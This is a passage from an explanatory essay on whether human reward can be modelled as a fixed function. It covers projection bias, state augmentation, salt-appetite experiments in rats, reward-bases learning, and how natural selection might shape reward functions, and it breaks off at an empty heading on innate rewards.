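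If semaglutide weakened the pull of alcohol cues, people should want a drink less as soon as they smell one. If it made drinking less rewarding, they might start as eagerly as before but stop sooner. In a smaller trial, described in Psychiatric News' *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption* (2026), 50 adults took semaglutide pills or a placebo for eight weeks. Both groups craved their favourite drink about equally when they held and smelled it in the laboratory, but outside the laboratory the semaglutide group had fewer drinks on the days when they drank. This looks more like a change in the reward from drinking than in the pull of the cue. However, the semaglutide group also reported less craving in daily life, the laboratory measure was a single question, and an earlier trial of a related drug found weaker brain responses to pictures of alcohol. Kelley (2026), in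 *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?*, adds that the pills reduced the number of days on which people used cannabis. If larger trials confirm that, it will be hard to explain by fullness, because cannabis has almost no calories.

### Predicting one's own rewards

It would be easier to keep track of all these changes if people could say in advance what they will find rewarding. They make a consistent mistake, which George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin named *projection bias* in 2003. People know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far:

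predicted reward = (1 − α) × (reward in the future state) + α × (reward in the present state)

If α is 0, the prediction is correct. If it is 1, the person assumes that they will always feel as they do now.

Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen had office workers in Amsterdam choose a snack in 1998 for delivery a week later. Some made the choice when they were hungry and others just after lunch, and the snack was due at one of those two times. These are the shares who chose something unhealthy, such as a chocolate bar:

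| | Will be hungry when it arrives | Will be full when it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry now | 78% | 42% |
| Full now | 56% | 26% |

People took their future hunger into account, but their present hunger also influenced them, though it had nothing to do with next week's snack. This happened even though they had been hungry in the late afternoon thousands of times before. If we treat the percentages as a rough measure of reward, the 56% implies an α of 0.42 and the 42% implies 0.31.

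People also misjudge their future preferences when more is at stake. Shoppers who order winter clothes from a catalogue on an unusually cold day are more likely to return them. Gary Badger and colleagues found that people in treatment for heroin addiction put a higher price on an extra dose of medication due in five days if they were craving it when asked. Healthy people in Riis's study expected life on dialysis to feel far worse than patients' own reports suggested.

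Over longer periods, people seem to underestimate how much they will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people in 2013. At every age, people expected their personalities, values and tastes to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older said theirs had changed over the last ten. Some of this gap may come from the older people misremembering and exaggerating how much they had changed. Their answers about concert prices depend less on memory, because people usually know which band they used to love. On average, people would pay $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

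This limits what a modeller can learn by asking people about their future rewards. A teenager who says they will never want children is partly describing their present rewards, and so is a smoker who says after a cigarette that giving up will be easy. To correct such answers, the modeller would need to know α and the person's state when they answered. Asking people about rewards while they are receiving them avoids this problem, but their answers then describe only their present state and age.

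## Whether a changing reward function is a fixed one with more inputs

Perhaps human reward only seems to change because modellers leave things out of the state. Suppose a bowl of ice cream gives someone a reward of 8 when they are hungry and 1 when they are full. If x is the external situation and reward is r(x), the function changes several times a day. If u is the internal state and reward is

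r(x, u)

then a single rule gives 8 for ice cream eaten hungry and 1 for ice cream eaten full, and the rule never changes. This is state augmentation, and it is the most serious objection to the claim that human reward resists modelling.

The same trick works for nearly everything that seems to change a person's rewards. For hamsters at puberty, u includes testosterone. For the customer who notices the pistachio, it includes the menu. For someone getting used to a higher salary, it includes what they have come to expect. Expectations depend on the past, so in general

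uₜ = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ₋₁)

and reward becomes a fixed function of the person's whole history. If nothing else works, the modeller can add the date. A rule that gives ice cream 10 in 1990 and 4 in 2026 is as fixed as any other. More inputs don't rescue a goal that limits average risk, as Hamidi and Deacon point out, but no change over time can defeat the method. The objection is therefore correct as mathematics. It is less clear how much it helps anyone who wants to write down, predict or learn a person's rewards.

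### Stable tastes in economics

Stigler and Becker (1977) made an economic version of this argument in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They proposed that tastes hardly change over time or differ between people. When behaviour changes, they argued, an economist should look for a change in prices or incomes rather than settle for saying that tastes changed.

Music looks like a counterexample. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the more they want to hear. Stigler and Becker reply that what people want is not music but musical *appreciation*, M, which they produce from listening time t and skill S:

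M = M(t, S)

Past listening builds up skill. Suppose a beginner gets 2 units of appreciation from an hour of Bach and an experienced listener gets 6. A unit then takes the beginner 30 minutes and the experienced listener 10, so the experienced listener seeks more units. Whether they also spend more hours listening depends on how many more they seek. If someone goes from 4 units a week as a beginner to 18 with experience, their listening rises from two hours to three. If they go from 4 to 9, it falls to an hour and a half.

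Heroin works the other way, because past use makes euphoria harder to produce. Suppose a dose gives a new user 10 units of euphoria and later gives only 5, so that the price of euphoria has doubled. If the user cuts back from 10 units to 8, they need 1.6 doses instead of one. They take more heroin and get less euphoria, though their taste for euphoria has not changed. This fits quite well with the theory that drugs lower a user's baseline mood, but poorly with sensitisation, because a sensitised user wants the drug more without getting more pleasure from it.

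In terms of reward functions, the fixed function rewards appreciation and euphoria, and skill and tolerance are part of u. Other theorists keep fundamental desires fixed in a different way. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* describes one model that traces every change in preference to new information, and another that also allows changes in prior beliefs. Both models fit the person who goes off a doughnut after reading its calorie count, but not the juvenile hamster, which learns nothing about females from a testosterone injection.

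### Slot machines that pay in friendship

Imagine three slot machines that pay in food, friendship and rest, with odds that never change.

| Machine | Food | Friendship | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 60% |

A hungry player gets a reward of 10 from machine A, which gives food, and nothing from the other two machines, so A is the best choice. Later the player is full but lonely, and machine B is the best choice. In a second example, three ordinary machines each pay £10 or nothing. Machine A pays out 60% of the time and the others 20%, until the owner secretly changes the odds so that B pays out 60%.

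If players notice only how rewarding each pull was, the two problems are the same. Both players will keep pulling A for a while after the switch and take equally long to discover B. A light showing the current odds would help the player at the money machines, just as a feeling of loneliness would help the other player. Whether we say that the reward function changed or that the world did is therefore partly a choice of description. It matters much more to a learner whether they can sense what changed.

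If players also keep track of *what* they won, a change in their needs is easier to cope with than a change in the world. Like the agent that stored food and water separately, someone who has kept tallies of food, friendship and rest can go straight to machine B as soon as they feel lonely. Without the light, players at the money machines can't adjust this way, because they can't work out the new odds from their old winnings.

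### Ten billion internal states

Each added input multiplies the number of cases. Ten internal variables with ten levels each have ten billion combinations. Someone who spent one second in each would need about 317 years to get through them all in a single external situation.

This rules out listing the cases but not writing a formula for them. The drive formula covers ten needs using ten set points and two exponents. The number of cases is a much bigger problem for inputs that nobody has a formula for, such as a vegetarian's convictions. It is also a problem for an animal that must learn from experience which actions are rewarding in which bodily states. But an animal that treats similar states alike can learn this in far fewer than ten billion trials.

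A short formula is also of limited use to an observer who can't see u. Suppose a man eats ice cream every evening he is hungry, which is half of all evenings, and at no other time. An observer who doesn't know whether he is hungry can predict his choice no better than a coin toss, and may conclude that he chooses at random, even though his hunger fully determines what he does. The observer could try to work out his hunger from a record of his meals, but would need to know how quickly he digests them and how hungry he was at the start. Statistical methods can sometimes recover hidden states from behaviour. When they can't, the man's reward function is hard to find and use, but that isn't evidence that he has no fixed one.

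### A function that fits anything

The more damaging reply is that a fixed reward function with enough inputs can fit any behaviour. *Reward Function Design* repeats a 2018 argument by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, that an agent with preferences over whole histories can do anything and still count as acting optimally. For any person, we can define a reward function that gives 1 to whatever they did next, given everything that had happened up to then, and 0 to everything else. Every person then maximises reward perfectly, even when they fall down the stairs by accident.

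Over ten evenings, someone can accept or refuse ice cream in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sequences. A reward function that takes the whole history as input can fit all of them, so fitting the person's choices is not evidence for it. Suppose instead that reward can depend only on whether the person is hungry, and that we know which evenings they were hungry. Leaving ties aside, only four sequences are now possible: always accept, never accept, accept only when hungry, and accept only when full. Someone choosing at random would match one of the four about 0.4% of the time, so a match is some evidence for the restricted function.

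State augmentation therefore explains behaviour only when the modeller restricts the added inputs, u. There should be few of them, and the modeller should be able to measure them without looking at the choices they are supposed to explain. Testosterone is a suitable input because an experimenter can inject it and observe the effect, but the date is unsuitable because a rule fitted to this year's choices can't be used to predict next year's.

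Critics make a similar complaint about Stigler and Becker. A Mises Daily article, published by an institute that promotes a rival school of economics, accuses them of defining changes in taste out of existence by renaming them changes in "consumption capital". Stigler and Becker themselves call their hypothesis trivial, since it only tells economists to apply ordinary economic logic as widely as possible, but they also call it demanding, because economists can no longer use taste as an excuse whenever an explanation fails. An explanation based on prices is more constrained than one based on tastes, because people should buy less of a good when it becomes more expensive. The theory also predicts that a tax will reduce the use of harmfully addictive goods only slightly, and that old people will adapt less than young people to a permanent change in their surroundings, because they have fewer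 years to benefit from new skills.

These are real predictions, but the theory is hard to test because nobody can measure a person's stock of "euphoric capital" separately from their drug use. Becker and Kevin Murphy later developed it into a theory of rational addiction, in which people smoke less now if they expect cigarettes to cost more next year. Several studies of cigarette sales seemed to confirm this. But in 2004 Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the standard test to milk and found that it also appeared to be addictive, which suggests that the test can produce false positives.

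### The salt experiment

The best evidence on what a larger state can and can't explain comes from rats that ran to a lever they had learned to hate. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) fitted 12 rats with tubes that could squirt liquid into their mouths. When a metal lever slid out of one wall, with a sound, the rats got sugar water. When a different lever slid out of the opposite wall, they got a very salty solution. A third lever predicted nothing. The rats didn't have to press a lever to get the liquid.

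After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and sometimes flattened themselves against the wall farthest from the salt lever. The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that gave them their first shortage of salt, and the next day showed them the levers without any liquid.

The rats went for the salt lever the first time it appeared, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't increase, and they still ignored the third one. More than 80% of them made the mouth and paw movements that rats make when they taste something nice. When the researchers gave them the salt later that day, the rats made 40 times as many of these movements in response to it as before, but the lever became no more attractive. About five days later, after their sodium levels had returned to normal, the lever had lost much of its appeal,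 even though they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

The result doesn't seem to depend on levers. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes earlier experiments in which rats tasted salt mixed with something bitter or sour. When the rats later became short of salt for the first time, they sought out the bitter or sour liquid even when it contained no salt.

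A rat that learned purely by experience could not do this, even if its state included its sodium level. Training would give it a learned value for one combination, say

V(salt lever, normal sodium) = −3

but it would have no experience of the salt lever with low sodium. If it treated this as an entirely new situation, the value would still be at its starting point of 0, and the rat would ignore the lever. If it generalised from the most similar situation it knew, the value would be about −3, and it would run away.

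The experiment is a problem for a theory of learning, not for the fixed reward function. That function could have made salt rewarding to a salt-starved rat since birth, even though the rats had never been short of salt before. In fact, the experiment supports the existence of an innate rule that covers bodily states an animal has never been in. A theory of learning has to explain how the rats could act on this part of the rule before receiving any reward from it.

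### How the rats might have done it

The rats may have used a model of the world to predict what the lever would bring. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) argues that they must have known the lever meant *salt*, not just something bad. But ordinary planning would also have failed, because a planner judges a predicted outcome by how good it was in the past, and the rats had only unpleasant memories of strong salt. They had to combine the predicted taste with the current state of their bodies.

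Dayan and Berridge revive Pavlov's idea that a signal comes to activate some of the brain regions that respond to the thing it predicts. If the lever partly activates the brain's response to a salty taste, and a shortage of sodium makes that response pleasant, the rat doesn't need to imagine the future. The rats' reactions to the lever alone fit this idea well.

But animals don't always revalue things so readily. In some experiments, rats newly short of salt did not perform actions that had earlier produced salt until they had tasted it again. After long training, animals often keep responding to a cue for a food that has since become associated with illness. Dayan and Berridge suggest that long training makes the prediction less specific, so that a cue for watermelon becomes a cue for something juicy and pleasant, and learning to dislike watermelon no longer affects the response to the cue.

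Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic theory explains why the need for sodium changes the response to the taste of salt, but not why it changes the response to the lever. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models the change in the taste response with a drive function. But the agents in such models store a single total value for each cue, such as the lever, so they have to taste the salt again before that value changes.

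Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, solve this by storing the parts of the total separately, like the slot-machine player with three tallies. They write reward as a weighted sum,

r(x, u) = m₁(u)r₁(x) + m₂(u)r₂(x) + …

where r₁ might be the amount of salt in a situation, r₂ the amount of sugar, and each weight m is how much the body currently wants that thing. The animal learns a separate value for each, using the usual prediction error, and adds them up only when it needs to choose:

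V(x, u) = m₁(u)V₁(x) + m₂(u)V₂(x) + …

Suppose the salt lever predicts 1 unit of salt and the sugar lever 1 unit of sugar. If the weights are −3 for salt and 3 for sugar, the levers are worth −3 and 3. When the rat runs short of sodium, the weight for salt rises to 3. Both levers are now worth 3, though the rat has learned nothing new. When its sodium recovers, the salt lever is worth −3 again. The weight could be proportional to the set point for sodium minus its current level, which is negative when the body has too much and positive when it has too little.

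Robinson and Berridge instead use the version of Zhang's formula that adds a term to the cue's stored value. Adding 6 would turn the salt lever's −3 into 3, but it would also raise the sugar lever from 3 to 9. The rats were no more attracted to the sugar lever than before, so the added term must be specific to salt (unless their attraction to the sugar lever was already at its maximum). A salt-specific term makes the two theories rather similar.

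Separate storage also saves a great deal of memory. Millidge and colleagues simulated a room of 36 squares with three kinds of reward. Here is how many numbers different methods would need, leaving aside the rewards themselves:

| Method | What it stores | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Experience over the larger state | A value for each square, with three needs at ten levels each | 36,000 |
| Successor representation | How much each square leads to each other square | 1,296 |
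| Planning | Where each of four moves leads from each square | 144 |
| Reward bases | Three values for each square | 108 |

With ten needs instead of three, the first method would require 360 billion numbers and reward bases 360. Planning requires few numbers but a lot of calculation every time the animal chooses.

This method works only for needs that evolution or earlier learning has already provided for, because the animal must track a reward such as salt from the start, before it has ever been useful. The stored values also depend on how the animal behaved in the past. Suppose someone at the kitchen door always turns right, towards the fridge, and never left, towards the tap. Their stored water value for the kitchen door is 0, and it stays 0 however thirsty they get. In the simulated room, agents with reward bases adapted quickly when a different object became valuable, but still needed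 some retraining.

The simplest version also can't explain why starlings prefer a food source they found when hungry, because the stored amounts of food would be the same for both sources. Millidge and colleagues account for this by assuming that animals learn faster about whatever they currently need.

The evidence from brains is limited. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey and found that 7 responded differently to signals for juice and for banana, even after accounting for how much the monkey liked each. Most neurons seemed to carry a mixture of signals, which is compatible with the theory. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite. The brain may therefore revalue salt outside the dopamine circuit that the theory describes.

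A similar method, the *successor representation*, stores how often each situation tends to lead to each of the others, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying these numbers by the current rewards gives the current values. The method can handle any new reward function without preparation, but it has the same trouble with the kitchen door, because its numbers also come from old behaviour.

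Other linear methods avoid that trouble. Emanuel Todorov showed in 2009 that in a special class of problems, where the cost of an action is how far it departs from a default behaviour, one can blend the best solutions for several goals into the best solution for a new one. The blend applies to exponentials of the values:

e^V = w₁e^V₁ + w₂e^V₂ + …

A driver equally drawn to the left and right turns at a junction then takes each with some probability, instead of averaging them and driving straight ahead off the road. This works only if the final rewards combine by the same formula and the rewards along the way are the same for every goal. Few everyday problems meet these conditions exactly.

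None of these methods can determine how rewarding salt is to a rat that has never lacked it. That value has to come from somewhere else, most likely an innate rule linking sodium to reward. In that sense, all of the methods assume a fixed r(x, u).

### Selling people their own lunch

People whose preferences change with their needs look easy to exploit. A trader could buy a sandwich for £1 from someone who has just had lunch, sell it back for £5 when they are hungry, and do the same the next day. This resembles a *money pump*, a series of trades that someone accepts one at a time, even though the only overall effect is that they lose money. *Reward Function Design* discusses a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap it back, and repeats this until they run out of money.

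But an owner who knows they will be hungry later has no reason to sell the sandwich for £1. They can keep it for dinner, and if it will be worth £5 then, it is worth nearly £5 now. The trader can profit only if the owner forecasts badly. The office workers' choices imply an α of 0.42 in the formula for projection bias. With that α, a full person who sees no present value in a sandwich would predict that it will be worth 0.58 × £5, or £2.90, at dinner, so the trader can make at most £2.10.

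Even people who forecast their own hunger badly don't lose much. The pizza customer can go round the cycle of trades hundreds of times in an evening, but the trader has to wait for the sandwich owner to get hungry again, so three meals a day would bring in £6.30 at most. If a shop next door sells sandwiches for £3, the trader's profit falls to 10p a sandwich. The owner might even be glad of the service, since someone without a fridge could reasonably pay to have food taken away after lunch and brought back at dinner.

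State augmentation explains why these preferences are consistent. A sandwich when full and a sandwich when hungry are different outcomes, so someone can prefer money to the first and the second to money without having circular preferences. We could make the pizza customer's choices consistent in the same way, by supposing that the customer enjoys making the waiter run back and forth. But we can check whether someone is hungry before they trade, whereas the customer's enjoyment is so far only a guess that fits the behaviour.

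Some changes make a person's preferences at one time conflict with their preferences at another. Someone trying to stop drinking might pay £10 every morning to have the drinks cabinet locked, and £10 every evening to have it opened. The full person and the hungry person agree that the sandwich is best eaten at dinner, but this person disagrees with themselves, between morning and evening, about whether to have the same drink. Adding craving to u doesn't resolve the conflict, because the person may know in the morning exactly how rewarding the drink will be and still not want to have it. If they forecast well, they would save the £20 by not paying for a lock they will later pay to open, but they would still drink.

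## How natural selection shaped human reward

The rats that ran to the salt lever had never been short of salt before, so they could not have learned from experience that salt is rewarding when they lack it. They must have inherited this rule. Presumably, rats with the rule left more descendants than rats without it. It is less obvious why selection would produce a reward for salt, rather than a single reward for having descendants.

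Descendants come too late and too rarely for an animal to learn from them. Asterisk's essay points out that an animal learning only from survival and reproduction would die or fail to mate before it learned anything. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) cites an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time. Someone who learned the value of sex only from births would need about 150 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing one, and the birth would come nine months after the encounter. Learning which foods lead to healthy babies would be hopeless, because a person eats tens of thousands of meals and has a handful of children. The economist Arthur Robson argued that rewards for nearer goals, such as getting certain nutrients, make learning possible because they give an animal far more data.

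### The optimal reward function

Singh and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. Start with a learner, the environments it might be born into, a set of candidate reward functions and a measure of fitness. The *optimal reward function* is the candidate whose learner achieves the highest expected fitness across those environments:

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is everything that happens to a learner with reward function r during its life, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over environments and over chance events within them.

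The evolution of reward involves two searches, one inside the other. Selection searches for a good reward function over many lives, and each learner searches for rewarding behaviour within its own life. Selection can capture only what the environments have in common, such as the fact that water relieves thirst, so each learner has to find out for itself where the river is. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues note that if one of the candidate reward functions rewards fitness itself, the optimal function can't do worse than that candidate. They ran simulations to test whether it could do better.

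In the first, each learner lived for 75,000 steps in a grid of 6 by 6 squares, which walls divided into four rooms. One corner always had food and another always had water, but the corners varied from life to life. Eating added one to fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty learner couldn't eat, and after a drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. This was the best one:

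| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Just eaten | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The learners were hungry nearly all the time, and when hungry they received a penalty of 0.04 for also being thirsty, even though thirst isn't part of the fitness measure. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone penalized thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. Some functions rewarded not being thirsty so heavily that the learners drank a lot and ate too little.

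We can see roughly why a small penalty is enough. A drink prevents thirst for about ten steps, which avoids a total penalty of about 0.4 (10 × 0.04), while a meal gives a reward of about 0.5. A thirsty learner therefore has a reason to drink before it learns that drinking makes eating possible, and then a reason to leave the water for food.

The penalty helps learners that start out knowing nothing. A learner that already understood its world would not need it, because it would know that drinking leads to eating. The learner also matters in another result, where a function that gave a positive number for eating and 0 for everything else did very badly, far worse than one that gave a small negative number for everything else. The same behaviour is best under both functions, since subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. But negative rewards make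 the places a learner has tried look worse than those it hasn't, so it explores more. Working out what people find rewarding therefore requires knowing how brains learn, as well as what ancestral life was like.

The 1.0 in the table, which looks like a bonus for being thirsty after a meal, is probably an accident. Thirst returns immediately after about one meal in ten, so the number has little effect on behaviour and the search hardly tested it. Human rewards may well have similar features that no past advantage explains.

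In a second simulation, the food was in boxes. The learner had to open a closed box and eat at the next step, before the prey escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 candidate reward functions made hunger less unpleasant when a box was half open (−0.01) than at other times (−0.05). Its learners spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and when food finally appeared they were ready to eat it. This looks a lot like a kitten's play, and the learners likewise had no idea what it was for. But the simulation was designed to let the reward depend on the boxes, so it shows only that selection can reward play when a suitable signal is available.

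An animal also has to be able to learn from its reward function in a single life. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) makes this a condition of survival in its artificial evolution of reward programs. A program survives only if the learner trained on it for a fixed time scores higher on it than a random learner and at least as high as every learner trained on another program.

### Rewards that evolve through birth and death

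Singh and colleagues scored every function and picked the winner. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, left the choice to births and deaths. Their simulated animals moved around an arena looking for food. Eating raised an animal's energy, while moving and the passing of time lowered it, and animals with more energy lived longer and had more offspring. Each newborn inherited its parent's reward function with small random changes:

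reward = w(food) × food eaten + 0.01 × w(movement) × force of movement

The weights for food and movement both started near 0 and could range from −10 to 10. After 300 to 400 generations, the weight for food was almost always positive in all five runs, and mostly above 4. Since movement uses energy, Kanagawa and Doya expected it to carry a small penalty, like fatigue. Three runs produced one, but the other two produced a large reward for movement. They guess that this reward gets newborns moving before they have found any food, although it makes experienced animals waste energy.

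The same world and the same rules therefore led to two very different reward functions, so even a complete account of the pressures on our ancestors might not let us predict what we find rewarding. The pressures also have to be strong to shape reward consistently. In a smaller arena, where animals ate about four and a half times as much, the weight for food stayed low and the weight for movement followed no pattern, probably because finding food was too easy for the reward function to matter. When the food kept moving from corner to corner, most animals' reward functions penalized movement in all five runs.

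Selection can also maintain different reward functions in the same population. *Learning to Cooperate* (Dridi and Akçay, 2018) modelled pairs of learners repeatedly playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Genes determined how rewarding a learner found each of the four outcomes, independently of the outcome's effect on fitness. Genes that made mutual cooperation pleasant and being exploited unpleasant tended to be stable. Genes for selfish rewards, which led learners to always defect, could also do well, but genes for purely unselfish rewards survived only in special conditions. If human evolution was similar, people may differ in their innate rewards, and a model of human reward would need some parameters that vary from person to person.

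### A shortcut that selection never met

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tested what happens when learners with a carefully selected reward encounter something new. The learners had four artificial needs, which they met by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or working a door or box. Their reward was homeostatic, equal to the fall in drive as they met these needs. A computer search adjusted twelve numbers, such as how fast each need grew back, to find the reward that best helped learners solve two puzzles with keys and doors.

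The search found a reward that helped learners on a third puzzle that it had not used. Learners with this reward had an average success rate of 0.457 over their training, compared with 0.004 for learners rewarded only for solving the puzzle. Learners given a reward that Metoyer had designed by hand around the right key and door averaged 0.768.

Metoyer then retrained learners on one of the original puzzles with one extra action, which set all their needs to zero without further effort. The average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 of learners with no artificial needs. All 20 learners had mastered the puzzle without the extra action, but only 4 did with it.

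Late in training, these learners used the shortcut on only 7.9% of steps, compared with the 14.3% expected from choosing at random among the seven actions, so they were not pressing the button endlessly like Olds and Milner's rats. The reward itself is a likelier explanation. Three of the four needs never grew back, so one use of the shortcut collected all the reward for picking up keys and opening doors, and left little to guide the learner towards the lock.

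Metoyer concludes that selection works only against failures that occur while it is operating. This is probably part of why addictive drugs are so dangerous to people. Our ancestors never encountered purified cocaine, so selection could not favour reward systems that could withstand it.

### Why selection would reward the means

Economists have reached similar conclusions by algebra. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, a person can accept or refuse an option, such as eating a steak. Someone who accepts survives to reproduce with probability p, and someone who refuses does so with probability q. The person doesn't know these probabilities and has to estimate the difference between them from imperfect evidence. Call the estimate δ. Reproducing has a utility of 1, and eating the steak may have a utility of its own, y, so the person eats whenever

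y + δ > 0

If the estimates were always right, the best value of y would be 0. People would eat only to have children, and enjoying food would lead them to eat too much. When the estimates are unreliable, the best y is the one that makes people indifferent exactly when eating and refusing are equally good for them.

Suppose the true difference between p and q averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. This is zero when δ is −0.2, so the best y is 0.2. People then eat even when they think it is a slightly bad idea, and on average they are right to. If the estimates are almost worthless, so that the true difference averages 0.1 + 0.05δ, the best y is 2. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so no belief could persuade these people not to eat. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why it is so hard to stop blinking or to suppress a cough at a dinner party, since people hardly ever have good evidence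 that they should.

The size of a reward in this model depends on how badly people misjudge an action in close cases, not directly on how important the action is. If people enjoy sex and can see that courtship leads to it, courtship needs no reward of its own, however much it matters to reproduction. A modeller who listed everything that helped our ancestors survive would therefore include many things that have no innate reward.

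Samuelson and Swinkels argue that natural selection could more easily change what people like than give them better beliefs. In their example, a mutation can easily make someone like carrots a little more, whereas building in knowledge of vitamin A and everything it does in the body would take a vast number of coordinated changes.

The model can also explain temptation. Suppose the best bonus for eating a steak already on the table is 0.5, because people are bad at judging the risk of a famine next year. The best bonus for a steak they would have to hunt is only 0.2, because hunters know a good deal about the dangers. A single value of y can't provide both bonuses. But selection could set y at 0.2 and add a penalty of 0.3 for leaving a visible steak uneaten, which makes the difference between eating and refusing 0.5 at the table and 0.2 on the hunt. People would then hunt when it made sense,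 and they would feel worse after resisting a steak than if they had never seen it. Similarly, many people can easily leave cashews in the pantry but not in a bowl on the coffee table.

This is an ingenious account of why the options a person turns down affect how they feel, but with different assumptions the same algebra implies that resisting a steak would feel pleasant. Nobody has measured how well our ancestors judged famines or hunting trips, so the account remains only a possible explanation.

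### A signal with a limited range

The context effects described earlier might also have evolved for a simpler reason. Rayo and Becker's *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007) treats happiness as a measuring instrument that people use to compare their options. The instrument has two limits. A brain can produce only so much happiness, and a person can't tell two options apart if the happiness they expect from each is nearly the same. An eye has similar limits, and its pupil widens in the dark to compensate.

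Suppose that happiness runs from 0 to 100, that people don't notice differences smaller than 1, and that a day's gathering can bring in from 0 to 1,000 pieces of fruit, depending on the season. Today one route would bring in 50 pieces and another 54. If happiness is proportional to fruit, the routes score 5 and 5.4, and the gatherer can't tell which is better. If the scale covers only 40 to 60 pieces, they score 50 and 70, and the difference is easy to notice. But in a good season, when the routes bring in 500 and 504, both would score 100. The range the scale covers has to change with the season for it to be useful all year.

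In the model of Rayo and Becker, the best scale is an extreme one, with full happiness at or above some threshold and none below it. The threshold is the amount that a person making the best possible choices should expect, so it depends on whatever predicts that amount. If good conditions tend to last, yesterday's haul is a good predictor, and people get used to whatever they have. If everyone shares the same luck on a given day, what the neighbours brought home today is informative too. When both are true, the threshold is

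own output yesterday + neighbours' average today − neighbours' average yesterday

Suppose a man gathers 50 pieces of fruit every day, and his neighbours start gathering 70 instead of 60. On the first day of the change, his threshold is 50 + 70 − 60 = 60, and he is unhappy with his 50. The next day it is 50 + 70 − 70 = 50, and he is content again. The formula predicts that people mind a neighbour who has just become richer more than one who has always been rich.

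In these examples people's average happiness is the same in every period, whatever happened to them before. That fits the German data on marriage well, but not the data on unemployment and disability, where the drop in life satisfaction tended to last. The argument also doesn't show that the brain rescales reward itself, since rescaling would help a memory with a limited range just as much. The laboratory evidence seemed to favour distorted learning and memory over a distorted reward function.

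Anyone who foresaw this process could also make less effort today to lower tomorrow's standard. Rayo and Becker suggest that people don't do this because they don't foresee how far they will adapt. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, argue more generally that selection could reduce the problem by separating the utility that drives people's choices from the utility they later experience. If so, people's tendency to overestimate how much a success will please them has been useful because it keeps them working for it.

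### Mismatch

A reward that helped our ancestors can do harm in a world that differs from theirs, a problem biologists call *mismatch*. Sweetness was a good sign of energy when it came from ripe fruit and honey, but it is a worse guide to what to eat in a supermarket. Mismatch can arise even if the reward function stays the same, because the reward for eating sugar no longer correlates with fitness as it once did.

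People need oxygen, but the urge to breathe comes mainly from carbon dioxide building up in the blood. For our ancestors, low oxygen and high carbon dioxide nearly always occurred together. But a person in a room full of nitrogen still breathes out carbon dioxide as usual, so they can pass out from lack of oxygen and die without feeling short of breath.

In the mid-twentieth century, Niko Tinbergen found that animals often respond more strongly to an exaggerated imitation than to the real thing. Biologists call such an imitation a *supernormal stimulus*. Oystercatchers tried to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own, and gull chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a parent's head. In 1983, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with brown beer bottles, which were shiny and dimpled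 like a female beetle but far larger. The males' preference for large, shiny, brown things had served them well before there were bottles, and nothing in their past had set an upper limit on it.

Ice cream may be a supernormal stimulus for humans. Few natural foods apart from milk are rich in both fat and sugar, and in mice the two together trigger more dopamine release than either does alone.

Mismatch is possible because animals carry out the adaptations they have inherited and don't pursue fitness itself, as the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argued. Contraception is the clearest evidence. Sex remains rewarding even when people know it can't lead to a child, because the innate reward comes from sex itself. If men mainly wanted as many descendants as possible, they would compete to donate to sperm banks, but sperm banks often struggle to find donors. Similarly,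 Singh and colleagues' learners drank because thirst was unpleasant, and would have kept drinking even if thirst had no effect on eating.

Not every bad habit is a mismatch, and to show that one is, we need evidence that the past differed in the relevant way. This isn't straightforward even for sugar, since the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, eat a lot of honey when they can find it. Perhaps the effort of getting sugar has changed more than the supply, because getting honey means climbing a tree to raid a bees' nest.

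### How many rewards are innate

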